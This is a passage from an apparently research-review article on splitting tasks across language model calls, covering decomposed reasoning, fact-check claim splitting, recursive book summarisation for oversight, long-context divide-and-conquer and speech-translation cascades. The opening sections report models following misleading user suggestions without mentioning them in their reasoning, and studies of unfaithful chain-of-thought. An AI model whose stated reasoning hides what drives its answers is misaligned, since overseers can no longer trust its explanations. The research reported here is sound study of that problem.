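In the last test, the user said that a particular wrong answer seemed correct but that they would like to hear the model's view. Every method lost accuracy, and the reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. Subquestions in one context did worse than plain chain of thought, and both did worse than direct answers, which lost 16.6 points. Asking subquestions in one context didn't help because the suggestion was still in that context at every step. With fresh contexts, the model didn't see the suggestion while answering the subquestions, but it could still follow it when choosing the final answer.

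Subtracting these drops from the ordinary accuracies reverses the ranking. When questions came with a wrong suggestion, the isolated method answered about 73% correctly and chain of thought about 65%. At these rates, isolation would be more accurate overall if more than about 35% of questions came with a wrong suggestion. Few users mislead that often, but a developer who expects deliberate manipulation may accept lower accuracy on ordinary questions in exchange.

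One apparent gain came from lost context. In three further sets of questions, users described themselves and their opinions before asking about philosophy, politics or language technology. The isolated method disagreed with the user in 14.7% of cases, compared with 4.7% for chain of thought. A model that ignored the user's views would disagree in about half. But the subquestions often left out the user's opinions, so the model had no way to match its answers to them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't count this result as evidence of greater faithfulness.

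### Current reasoning models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three-way comparison on current reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) reports that pipelines of language models lose up to 40 accuracy points at the interfaces between their stages. This maximum doesn't show how much a typical pipeline loses.

According to a review of earlier work in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models are more faithful than other models but still far from perfectly faithful. The training that makes them accurate may also make them less faithful. *RFEval* (2026) compared versions of the same models and found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers consistently reduced faithfulness. It also found that an accurate model isn't necessarily a faithful one, so better accuracy scores since 2023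 don't show that the problem has gone away.

Estimates of how often models acknowledge what influenced their answers depend heavily on how researchers measure it. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 74.8% of the time, while an earlier study reported 39%. The newer study used more obvious hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed in between. A new test of answering subquestions in isolation would therefore need to run all three methods under the same conditions, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did.

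### Repairing the piece that fails

A badly worded subquestion can spoil the answer, but a person can find and fix it. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought did this for Elicit, its research assistant software. A developer starts with a simple split of the task, runs it on papers with known answers, and checks a record of every model call to find the step that failed. They then fix that step by dividing it further, giving it more context or adding worked examples, and repeat the process.

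The researchers tested this approach on three tasks. The first was to say whether a medical trial used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. The second was to list the experiments in a paper and the groups of participants in each, then report how well each group kept to its treatment. The third was to answer questions about research papers on language processing.

| Task | Before repair | After repair | Number of test items |
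|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| Which experiments? | 40% | 70% | 50 |
| Which groups? | 55% | 86% | 50 |
| How well did each group keep to its treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

The system was already split before the repairs, so these gains don't show that splitting a task works better than leaving it whole. One model ranked the paragraphs of a paper, and a second answered from the top paragraph alone. Most of the early errors happened because the second model saw only that paragraph. All 14 trials for which the first system got the placebo question wrong had used a placebo, and each time the ranking model had missed the clearest passage about it.

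The system closest to an unsplit one put the paper into a single prompt. It was right 69% of the time on whether there was a placebo and 30% on what the placebo was, well below the repaired system. Reppert and colleagues reported no such comparison for the other two tasks. They thought splitting helped mostly by letting the model use long documents better, a benefit that should shrink as models get better at reading them. They also believed split systems were ahead at the time because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one call.

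Some of the gain had little to do with splitting. On the language-processing papers, better selection of paragraphs raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and worked examples then raised it to 69%. A simple rule that searched for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" was 94% accurate on whether there was a placebo, although it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time.

The most elaborate split also contributed almost nothing. It copied how the developers themselves read a trial, by listing the groups, describing each one, asking whether any received a placebo, and checking whether participants could tell. Nearly all the improvement on the first question came from a cruder method that asked every paragraph the same question and combined the answers. The record of model calls revealed this. It also showed that paragraph selection caused all 51 cases in which the system wrongly reported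 no information about adherence to treatment. Splitting a task may or may not make a system more accurate, but it helps a developer find which part to repair.

### Cutting a text into single claims

Fact-checking software often splits a finished text into short claims, searches for evidence about each, has a model judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and combines the results. Because the text is split after it is written, only the checker loses context.

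Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, give the example of a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson that says she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. On its own, the claim identifies her only by name, so a checker can match it to a document about a different Ann Jansson and wrongly judge it true.

Researchers tested how missing context affects fact-checking, using 726 claims from AI-written biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A judgment counted as correct only if it agreed with the human label and rested on a document about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for the bare claims, 74.7% after a model added enough detail to identify the person, and 76.2% with a looser rewriting. Even with the identifying detail, the checker correctly rejected only 38.8% of unsupported claims, up from 22.4% for the bare claims.

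Adding too much context causes a different error. "The album was released in 2018" might become "The *Blackpink in Your Area* compilation album was released in 2018". A document that confirms the date but doesn't call the album a compilation no longer supports the whole claim, so the checker may reject the claim even though the document confirms the date. In a controlled test, this kind of problem affected 1.7% of claims rewritten with one method and 9.6% of those rewritten with another. Gunjal and Durrett therefore recommend adding only what a claim needs to stand alone, and choosing details that many documents are likely to mention.

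Biographies of people with shared names are an unusually hard case. *VetScore* (2026), on answers to veterinary questions, reports a hand check of 120 passages that a model had split. Eleven had problems, mostly minor, and only two involved a reference that made no sense on its own. Correcting the splits changed scores by an average of 0.006 across all 120 passages.

Whether splitting helps also depends on the checker. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared checkers on claims from Wikipedia using balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%. Splitting each claim into about four pieces raised a weak checker's score from 54.8% to 56.9% but lowered a stronger one's from 80.0% to 71.1%. The stronger checker could already handle whole claims, so splitting them had less room to improve its score and more room to lower it.

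They explain this with a simple formula:

gain = A(pieces) × (1 − E_d) × (1 − E_r) − A(whole) × (1 − e_r)

Here A is the checker's accuracy on text of a given complexity, E_d is the chance of an error in the split, E_r is the accumulated chance of misleading search results over all the pieces, and e_r is that chance for a single search. As an invented example, suppose E_d is 6%, E_r is 8% and e_r is 2%. Splitting then raises accuracy by about 6 points for a weak checker that is right on 60% of whole claims and 75% of pieces, but lowers it by about 8 points for a strong checker that is right on 90% of whole claims and 93% of pieces. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the two kinds of error separately, so the formula explains the pattern but can't yet predict the result for a particular system.

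The best number of pieces depends on the length of the text. In one experiment, a model split each of 3,000 constructed passages, one to nine sentences long, into a set number of claims. For single sentences, the checker's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and mistaken findings and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.94 unsplit to 0.85 with nine pieces. For nine-sentence passages, it rose from 0.62 unsplit to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. A fixed splitting rule will therefore work badly for some texts, as *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also describes.

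Correcting errors in how a text is split can recover much of the lost performance. On a set of longer answers, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% without splitting and 57.9% with a method that split the text very finely. When Hu and colleagues had a model find and correct errors in the split, the score rose to 67.0%. Splitting too little can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a checker may accept a compound statement on evidence for only part of it.

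Stronger checkers may not need claims to be split. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but took two to four times as much time and money. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims lowered performance when the model also made several reasoning attempts. Some subquestions drew attention to side issues, and the extra attempts already covered different aspects of the claim.

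The evidence given to the checker matters as much as the checker itself. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims raised the F1 score by about 0.06 on one set when each piece had its own matching evidence. The gain almost disappeared when every piece had the same evidence for the whole claim. On another set, adding unreliable pieces without matching evidence lowered the score by about 0.07.

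## Book-length summaries built from summaries of parts

A reviewer can check a single claim against one passage, but judging a summary of a novel seems to require reading the novel. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presented book summaries as a test of scalable oversight. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) described how they trained GPT-3, an early large language model that could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, so the model had to work on them in pieces.

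### Summaries of summaries

A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. They repeated this until only one summary was left, usually after three rounds. At each step the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, to give it some idea of the story so far.

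People taught the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two attempts. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received for that step, either a short passage or a set of lower-level summaries, so they didn't have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the same data from people who read whole books would cost over 50 times as much per example. Anyone who doubted an isolated fact in the final summary could trace it back through the lower-level summaries to the original passage.

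To get this saving, a reviewer who checks a combined summary has to assume that the summaries it came from are correct, and won't notice if one of them is wrong.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and then rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but on average they were significantly worse than the human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the model's work on any single step, because the final summary contained the errors from every level.

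The gap between the model and the human readers doesn't show how much of the loss came from splitting, because GPT-3 couldn't read a whole book for comparison. Another test gives partial evidence. A second model answered questions about books and film scripts using either the final summary or the longer set of summaries one level below it. It scored 18.5 with the final summary and 21.0 with the lower level, on a measure of how closely its answers matched the wording of reference answers. The last round of combining had evidently removed some useful information. Moving the cuts at random also produced noticeably different summaries of the same book.

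### Details that matter only later

Wu and colleagues wrote that the summaries often read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* mentions Laura, a woman with aggressive breast cancer, but doesn't explain who she is or why she matters. The best human summary follows Obama from school in Hawaii to the presidency.

The model made some errors because it was given a passage without the surrounding text. In one scene of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A reviewer with the chapter could correct this.

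Missing details are harder to repair. Suppose that in chapter 2 of a detective novel, Dr Marsh argues with the mayor at a village fair and signs a petition with his left hand. In chapter 30, an inspector works out that a left-handed person wrote some threatening letters and arrests Marsh, but the chapter doesn't mention the petition. Whoever summarises chapter 2 records the argument but not which hand Marsh used, because nothing in the chapter makes it seem important. Whoever combines the summaries can then report the arrest but can't explain why the inspector suspected Marsh.

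Each step would pass inspection on its own. Giving the model earlier summaries doesn't help with chapter 30, because the summary of chapter 2 has already left out the clue. Recovering it requires rereading chapter 2 after chapter 30, and Wu and colleagues' procedure never went back to the text.

For this reason, Wu and colleagues named mysteries as a likely problem. They also described how summaries can lose the love or resentment that a writer builds up gradually through many small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, even though together they form a main theme of the book.

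### Merging summaries or updating one

An alternative is to keep one running summary and revise it after each piece, so that the model always has some account of what came before. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared this with merging separate summaries. It used 100 books averaging 190,000 tokens, all recently published to reduce the chance that the models had already seen summaries of them.

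Four experienced proofreaders read summaries by GPT-4 and marked every confusing passage. They found 840 errors in the summaries made by updating and 353 in those made by merging. Chang and colleagues sorted the errors into eight types.

| Type of error | What is wrong | Errors per 100 sentences, updating | Errors per 100 sentences, merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place appears without necessary context | 7.30 | 3.71 |
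| Event omission | An event appears without key details | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or perspective | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Salience | A detail adds nothing to the main plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | Facts about the plot or characters conflict | 0.97 | 1.03 |
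| Language | The grammar, spelling or wording is faulty | 0.82 | 0.71 |

More than half of the errors under either method were omissions. Dr Marsh's unexplained arrest would count as a causal omission. Inconsistency was the only type of error that was more common with merging, and the difference was slight. In one summary, a character marries his brother to a woman who seems to be their mother.

Chang and colleagues then had GPT-4 look for the same eight types of error, which let them test more models. The BooookScore is the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 finds none of these errors. People who checked the reported errors agreed with 78.2% of those found by GPT-4 and 79.7% of those marked by the proofreaders.

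| Model and length of each piece | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2,048 tokens | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2,048 tokens | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral, 2,048 tokens | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude 2, 2,048 tokens | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2, 88,000 tokens | 90.3 | 90.9 |

Updating gave the model more context but produced less coherent summaries. Chang and colleagues think this is because the instructions were harder to follow. For each piece, the model had to choose what to add, what to discard and whether to reorganise the summary. An average book in the collection has about 93 pieces at 2,048 tokens each but only three at 88,000 tokens, and Claude 2's score for updating rose by more than 12 points with the larger pieces. The number of rewrites probably mattered at least as much as the context the model had.

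The proofreaders also compared pairs of GPT-4 summaries. They preferred the updated summary for its level of detail in 83% of pairs and the merged one in 11%. They preferred the merged summary for structure, by 59% to 35%, but the overall preference was close, at 54% to 44%. Some readers would accept a less coherent summary in exchange for more detail.

Neither the proofreaders nor GPT-4 compared the summaries with the books, so a summary could score well by leaving things out. In the invented detective novel, removing Marsh's arrest would raise the score, because no sentence would then need explaining. Claude 2, reading 88,000 tokens at a time, made a similar omission when it summarized a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda. It left out the first generation's whole story and concentrated on the end of the book. Reading in large pieces made Claude 2's summaries more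 coherent but did not make them complete.

### Three sources of error

*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which splitting a long text can make the result worse: the pieces may depend on each other, the model may make mistakes within a piece, or the partial results may be combined badly. Longer pieces tend to produce more mistakes because a model's accuracy falls as its context grows, an effect called context degradation.

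Their formula gives the fraction of the ideal score that the whole system keeps:

ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model

To define each factor, let S be the score of an answer and y* the correct answer. Workers who each see one piece could at best return the reports a*, but they actually return â. The best possible way of combining reports is h*, and the system's actual way is h. Then:

ρ_task = S(h*(a*)) / S(y*)

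ρ_agg = S(h(a*)) / S(h*(a*))

ρ_model = S(h(â)) / S(h(a*))

The first factor measures the loss that remains even with perfect reports and perfect recombination. Marsh's left hand is an example, because there is no reason to mention it even in a flawless chapter summary. The second factor measures the loss from the actual recombination when the reports are perfect, and the third measures the effect of mistakes in the reports. Multiplying the factors cancels the middle terms and leaves S(h(â)) / S(y*), the system's score relative to the correct answer's.

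In an invented example, factors of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80 multiply to 0.684, so the system keeps about 68% of the ideal score. The losses add exactly if each is written as −log ρ, where ρ is the factor. Adding the plain shortfalls is nearly right when they are small. Here the shortfalls of 10%, 5% and 20% add to 35%, while the true loss is about 32%.

Recombination can fail even on a simple task, such as finding the second-smallest number in a list split into 1, 7, 8 and 2, 3, 9. The answer is 2, but if each worker returns the second-smallest number in its own half, the results are 7 and 3. The workers need to return their two smallest numbers instead. Xu and colleagues had a planning model rewrite the instructions in this way, and found that this reduced recombination errors compared with giving every worker the original question.

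### Changing the size of the pieces

Researchers can't observe the three factors directly, so Xu and colleagues varied the size of the pieces and measured how scores changed. Small pieces limit context degradation but cut more connections. The table gives scores on a scale from 0 to 1 for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, on texts of 128,000 tokens.

| Task | Whole text | 1,000-token pieces | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
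|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value in a list | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Find the kth largest or smallest number | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Answer open questions | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Answer questions with four choices | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Summarise | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Identify a speaker whose name is hidden | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

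Splitting helped on the lookup task because the value sits in one place, and any worker with the right piece can return it. But GPT-4o, a stronger model at the time, scored 1.00 on the whole text, so it didn't need splitting there. On the number task, GPT-4o scored only 0.33 with the whole list, and Llama scored higher at every piece size in the table.

Splitting hurt performance most in the task of identifying a speaker from a script. The evidence is in how characters talk to each other across many scenes. Llama did better as the pieces got larger, although it never did well.

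The open questions give weaker support for splitting than Xu and colleagues suggest. They say context degradation dominates on this task, but with Llama, only one of the seven piece sizes they tried, 16,000 tokens, clearly beat reading the whole text. Choosing that size after seeing all seven results also exaggerates the gain. GPT-4o-mini fits their account better, scoring 0.23 on the whole text and 0.42 at its best piece size.

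Summaries built from pieces of 8,000 tokens scored 0.28, compared with 0.19 for summaries made from the whole text. The score measures overlap in wording with a reference summary, so it can't show whether the plot still makes sense.

Overlapping neighbouring pieces by 1,000 tokens did little to restore the connections lost by splitting the text. With 16,000-token pieces, the score on open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54 and speaker identification stayed at 0.07. An overlap helps when a scene crosses the boundary between two pieces, but not when a relevant clue is 28 chapters away.

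A few documents can be enough to choose a piece size. When Xu and colleagues tried each size on five documents, they matched the best score on open questions for all three models they tested. On summaries, they matched the best score for one model and came within 0.04 of it for the other two.

They also prove that splitting performs better beyond some text length if a single model's loss grows faster than the length while the loss per piece stays bounded. The first condition is an assumption about models, and a model that handles long texts well may not meet it. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) connect this framework with handoff cost and derive a formula for the depth at which splitting starts to perform better.

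### Letting the model choose the pieces

Wu, Chang, Xu and their respective colleagues all had the workers read every piece in a fixed arrangement. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) instead lets the model choose how to divide the text. The system stores the input in a programming environment and initially gives the main model only the input's length, a short opening section and instructions for reading more. The model writes code to search or divide the text, which can also send any number of pieces to other copies of a model and save their answers. The main model receives a short extract of the results, then writes more code or gives its answer.

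Unlike a fixed tree of summaries, this arrangement lets the model go back to earlier text. After reading chapter 30 of the detective novel, it could search the earlier chapters for anyone using their left hand, though it would first have to infer that the search was worth making.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 as the main model, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering its calls. They compared this setup with GPT-5 reading the input directly and with an agent that repeatedly condensed what it had read.

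| Task | Input length in tokens | GPT-5, direct | Condensing agent | Recursive system | Average cost, direct and recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about computer code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | $0.13 and $0.11 |
| Questions across 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 | None and $0.99 |
| Label entries and combine the labels | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | $0.14 and $0.43 |
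| Find matching pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 | $0.16 and $0.33 |

GPT-5 accepts at most 272,000 tokens, so it could not read the thousand documents directly, and some of the code was also too long. The condensing agent used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to shorten the text, which probably made the agent look worse.

The labelling and pairing tasks are better tests of splitting because their inputs fit in the model's context window. On labelling, the recursive system gained 12 points, or about six more correct answers out of 50, at about three times the cost. The main results don't include a comparison with GPT-5 making several attempts on the same budget. The pairing result is much stronger. That task requires the model to consider nearly every pair of entries, and direct reading failed almost completely on an input far smaller than a novel.

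Costs also varied widely between runs. The typical recursive run was cheaper than the typical direct one, but a few runs in which the system struggled to find an answer raised the average.

Access to the text through code wasn't enough on the labelling task, where a version that could write code but not call other models scored 36.0, below direct reading. The calls mattered there because a program can easily count labels but can't assign them by meaning. But on the questions about code, another model, Qwen3-Coder, scored 66.0 without calls and 56.0 with them. Its score fell to 54.0 when Zhang and colleagues let the called models make further calls, and to 44.0 when they added another level of calls. They attribute this to programming mistakes, which also spread to the calls.

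A model can also split a problem badly. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long problems whose parts depend on each other. A recursive system raised the model's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but lowered its score in mathematics from 26.0% to 5.6% and in computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. When they added hints about how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6%, and the scores in mathematics (32.0%) and computer science (46.0%) rose above their original levels.

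This flexibility complicates checking. A reviewer could inspect each call's limited input and its answer, but because the model may divide the next text differently, the reviewer must also judge whether the code selected the right pieces. With Wu and colleagues' fixed split, every step was the same kind of task. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy and cost, but not how much work a human reviewer would have.

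### When the whole book fits

GPT-5's limit of 272,000 tokens is enough for an average book in Chang and colleagues' collection, so a developer no longer has to split a novel to fit it into a model, as was necessary when GPT-3 needed 200 separate passages. Reading the whole book at once also gives the model a chance to connect chapter 2 with chapter 30.

A model with the whole book in context may still miss that connection. GPT-5 scored only 44% on the labelling task with inputs less than half its context limit. Anchan and Sen cite a study of 18 production models whose performance declined as inputs got longer, though not equally across tasks. They also cite evidence that accuracy can fall with length even when a model has found the relevant passage.

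These results don't settle whether a current model summarises a novel better whole or in parts, because Zhang and colleagues' tasks have definite answers and Xu and colleagues' summaries came from 2024 models. The detective novel is a reason to prefer the whole book when a plot depends on scattered clues, while the pairing task is a reason to split the text when the model must examine nearly all of it.

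A developer could also split only the check. One model would read the whole book and attach a supporting passage to each statement in its summary, and a reviewer would compare each statement with its passage. This would catch an invented marriage proposal but not the omission of a generation of the family, because the summary would have no statement about it to check. Finding that omission takes a reviewer who knows the rest of the book, which is why Wu and colleagues paid people to read all 40 books for their final test.

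## Speech translation through a written transcript

A developer can split speech translation into two steps, with one model transcribing the speech and a second translating the transcript. Researchers call this a cascade. Anyone who knows the spoken language can read the transcript that passes between the two models. A direct model translates speech without an intermediate transcript.

### What the transcript leaves out

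Suppose a woman walks up to a shop and says, "I thought the shop was closed." If she stresses "thought", the shop is closed, as she suspected, but if she stresses "closed", it is open and she was wrong. A Spanish speaker would probably say "Ya decía yo que la tienda estaba cerrada" in the first case and "Creía que la tienda estaba cerrada" in the second. The English transcript is the same in both cases, so the second model can't determine from this line alone which translation is right, though the surrounding sentences may help. A reviewer who sees only this line can't spot a mistake either, because both translations fit the words.

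A plain transcript also loses tone and hesitation, so sarcasm can look sincere and a witness's long pause before "yes" disappears. It may not show who is speaking either. In Spanish, "I'm tired" is "estoy cansado" if a man says it and "estoy cansada" if a woman does, so a translator can't choose between them from the English words alone.

In *Cascade versus Direct Speech Translation* (2021), Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues looked for such losses in recorded TED talks. One speaker introduced some photos with "Photos like this: construction going on". The cascade ignored the pause and produced the Italian for "photos like this construction", while the direct model kept the break. But the researchers found only a handful of cases like this in 550 segments of speech. Of 31 questions, the cascade translated 24 correctly and the direct model 25. English questions are usually recognisable from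 their word order, but Italian relies more on intonation, so a cascade might lose more when translating from Italian.

### How a misheard word becomes a fluent mistranslation

Another speaker hesitated while saying "to the Egyptian government", and the cascade's German translation referred to an "eruptive" government. The translating model could not check the recording. Its sentence was grammatical, so a German reader could see that it was odd but not what had gone wrong. A model that writes well can make a recognition error harder to notice.

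Direct models make recognition errors too. One translated "big, scary guys" into the Spanish for "Big Kerry's guys", while the cascade got the phrase right. Bentivogli and colleagues counted 506 such errors in the cascade's translations and 407 in the direct model's across the three languages they tested. The true difference may be smaller, because they could find the cascade's errors in its transcripts but had to infer the direct model's errors from its translations.

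Rare names are a particular problem. *CVSS Corpus and Massively Multilingual Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2022) gives an example in which a third model read the translation aloud. The German sentence said that Mogadishu is the capital of Somalia. The written translation gave the name as "UgoDIShu", which the third model pronounced as several words, with "D" and "I" as letters. A direct model mostly copied the original sound of the name, and people could understand it, although the direct models in that experiment didn't translate better overall.

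Developers can limit this damage by giving the translation model several possible transcripts, or by training it on transcripts that contain errors. According to Bentivogli and colleagues, the best cascades of the time used the second method because it was simpler to build and maintain.

### Head-to-head results since 2018

The International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) runs a yearly competition. In 2018, the best cascade for English to German led the best direct model by 7.4 points on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. The lead fell to 1.6 points in 2019. In 2020, the best cascade led by 1.0 point when the organisers divided the audio into segments, but the best direct model led by 0.24 points when teams divided the audio themselves.

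Bentivogli and colleagues then built one system of each kind for German, Spanish and Italian, using similar technology. Professional translators listened to the audio and corrected the output, and the researchers measured how much the translators had to change.

| Translation from English into | Cascade: edits per 100 words | Direct model: edits per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| German | 28.7 | 30.2 |
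| Spanish | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Italian | 25.7 | 26.1 |

Only the Spanish difference was statistically significant. The researchers also asked language experts to identify which system had produced which translations. The German expert was right for 7 of 10 blocks of ten sentences, and the Spanish and Italian experts for 4 each. Bentivogli and colleagues concluded that the gap had closed, at least for English talks and these well-resourced languages.

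Cascades then moved ahead again. *Long-form Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2023) reports that they still led in translating complete recordings in the 2022 and 2023 competitions, although the two designs were about equal when systems had to translate while someone was still speaking. In *Hearing to Translate*, Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) report that cascades again did better in 2024 and 2025, especially those that combined a strong transcriber with a large language model. A cascade can adopt a better language model without retraining the transcriber. *NAIST Offline Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2025* describes strong results from combining the transcription model Whisper with a language model without further training, although the team entered two direct models.

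The lead varies, and *Towards Building Large Scale Datasets and State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Translation Systems* (2024) found the two designs closely matched for most of 14 Indian languages. IWSLT's *Offline ST track* (2026) reports that the organisers have made the task harder over the years, so results from different competitions aren't directly comparable.

Papi and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons, covering 13 language pairs. They tested 12 cascades, four direct speech models and six speech language models, which are large language models that also accept audio. Cascades were the most reliable overall, but the best speech language models matched or beat them in several settings. The direct speech models, an older design without a large language model, did worse than both.

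These systems differ in much more than whether they use a transcript. A closer comparison is between Qwen3-Omni, a speech language model, and four cascades that translated with the related text model Qwen3. The scores are automatic estimates of translation quality, with a maximum of 100.

| Test set and direction | Qwen3-Omni, direct | Whisper and Qwen3 | Best of the four cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
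| FLEURS, from English | 94.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| FLEURS, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| CoVoST2, from English | 87.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| CoVoST2, into English | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| European Parliament debates, from English | 91.8 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| European Parliament debates, into English | 87.4 | 86.2 | 87.9 |
| Online videos, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

The direct model led the Whisper cascade by an average of 1.9 points. Its lead over the best cascade for each test was only 0.5 points, though choosing the best one after seeing the scores favours cascades. Human judges usually agree with a difference of about 2 points on this measure. The extra training that let Qwen3-Omni process sound may also have improved its translation, so the transcript may not account for the whole gap.

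In a small human evaluation of other systems, a cascade averaged 81.7 out of 100, a speech language model 80.4 and an older direct model 78.3. The first two are too close to rank, because the evaluation had only 60 items per language pair and the best system varied by pair.

All the open models in this study had fewer than 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Newer commercial services translate speech live, including ones from Google DeepMind and OpenAI that appear in *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026). The Qwen3-Omni result suggests that the best direct systems will improve, but it doesn't show how these services compare with cascades.

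### Where each design wins

Direct translation has its clearest advantage when there is background noise. All but one of the speech language models that Papi and colleagues tested were at least as robust to noise as the cascades. When the audio was noisy, the transcription models often produced text that didn't match anything said, and the translation models, which received only the transcript, repeated or elaborated on it.

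Regional speech can also favour direct translation. When speakers switched from standard Mandarin to regional dialects, the score of a cascade of Whisper and the language model Aya fell by 39%, while that of Voxtral, a speech language model, fell by 18%. The advantage was much less clear for speech that mixes languages. On Mandarin conversations containing English, Voxtral scored 79.1 and the same cascade 78.8, while Qwen3-Omni scored 70.3.

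Cascades did better on long recordings. Two of the speech language models lost more than 90% of their score when translating whole talks instead of short segments, while several cascades lost almost nothing. Direct translation can also work well on whole talks, as it did with Voxtral. Voxtral processes the audio in pieces but joins the results before its language model translates them, so the model has the whole talk in context.

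Cascades beat every speech language model except Qwen3-Omni on emotional speech, even though their translators had no access to the speaker's voice. But the automatic score is based on written text, so a translation can score well for getting the words right even if it loses sarcasm or misplaces emphasis. The result is therefore weak evidence that tone doesn't matter.

Direct models also tend to leave more out. In the 2021 study, they missed 254 words across the three languages, compared with 197 for the cascades. In Papi and colleagues' human evaluation, the speech language model made ten omission errors and the cascade made six.

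The way a developer divides the transcript also affects translation quality. *Direct Speech Translation for Automatic Subtitling* (2022) compared direct and cascade models trained on the same data, and the direct model scored 3.9 BLEU points higher on average. This was partly because the cascade translated its transcript one caption at a time, so a badly placed cut could leave out words that the translator needed. A developer could avoid some of this loss by keeping the transcript and giving the translator more of it at once.

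Using one model doesn't necessarily save computation. Of the systems Papi and colleagues timed, Qwen3-Omni and the cascades with Aya were the slowest, and Voxtral was up to 33 times faster than those systems.

### Why splitting costs so little here

A transcript keeps most of the information a translator needs. In the TED talks, stress and pauses changed the meaning of few sentences, and the surrounding words can make the meaning clear in some of those. The transcript doesn't have to be perfect either. Bentivogli and colleagues used a transcriber that made about ten errors per 100 words, yet their cascade translated about as well as the direct model.

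Separate models can also learn from far more data. A transcriber needs speech with transcripts, and a translator needs texts with translations, both of which are common. Training a direct model from scratch takes recordings paired with translations, which are much scarcer. *FBK's Long-form SpeechLLMs for IWSLT 2026 Instruction Following* (2026) lists four collections that its team used for English speech paired with German translations, with 77 to 650 hours each.

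An early experiment supports this explanation. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) compared a direct model with a cascade built from matching parts. The direct model beat the cascade when both had the full training data, but lost to it when both had only some of the data. Cascades can also use paired recordings. In *Cascaded Models With Cyclic Feedback For Direct Speech Translation* (2020), Lam, Schamoni and Riezler used the quality of the final translation to improve the transcriber, and trained the translator on several versions of each transcript. Their cascade beat a direct model trained on the same data by up to 5.1 BLEU points.

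Speech language models weaken this advantage because they start from a language model already trained on huge amounts of text. As they improve, the case for a cascade will depend less on accuracy and more on the value of a readable transcript. A cascade may not be possible for languages with no written form.

Voice assistants can use the same design: one model transcribes a request, a language model answers it in text, and a third model speaks the answer. Good translation scores don't show that the design works as well for assistants. Someone who says "fine" angrily may need a different reply from someone who says it cheerfully, even if a translator could use the same word for both. A fair comparison with an assistant that processes speech directly would use the same language model in both and include requests whose right answer depends on the speaker's voice.

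### What a checker gains from the transcript

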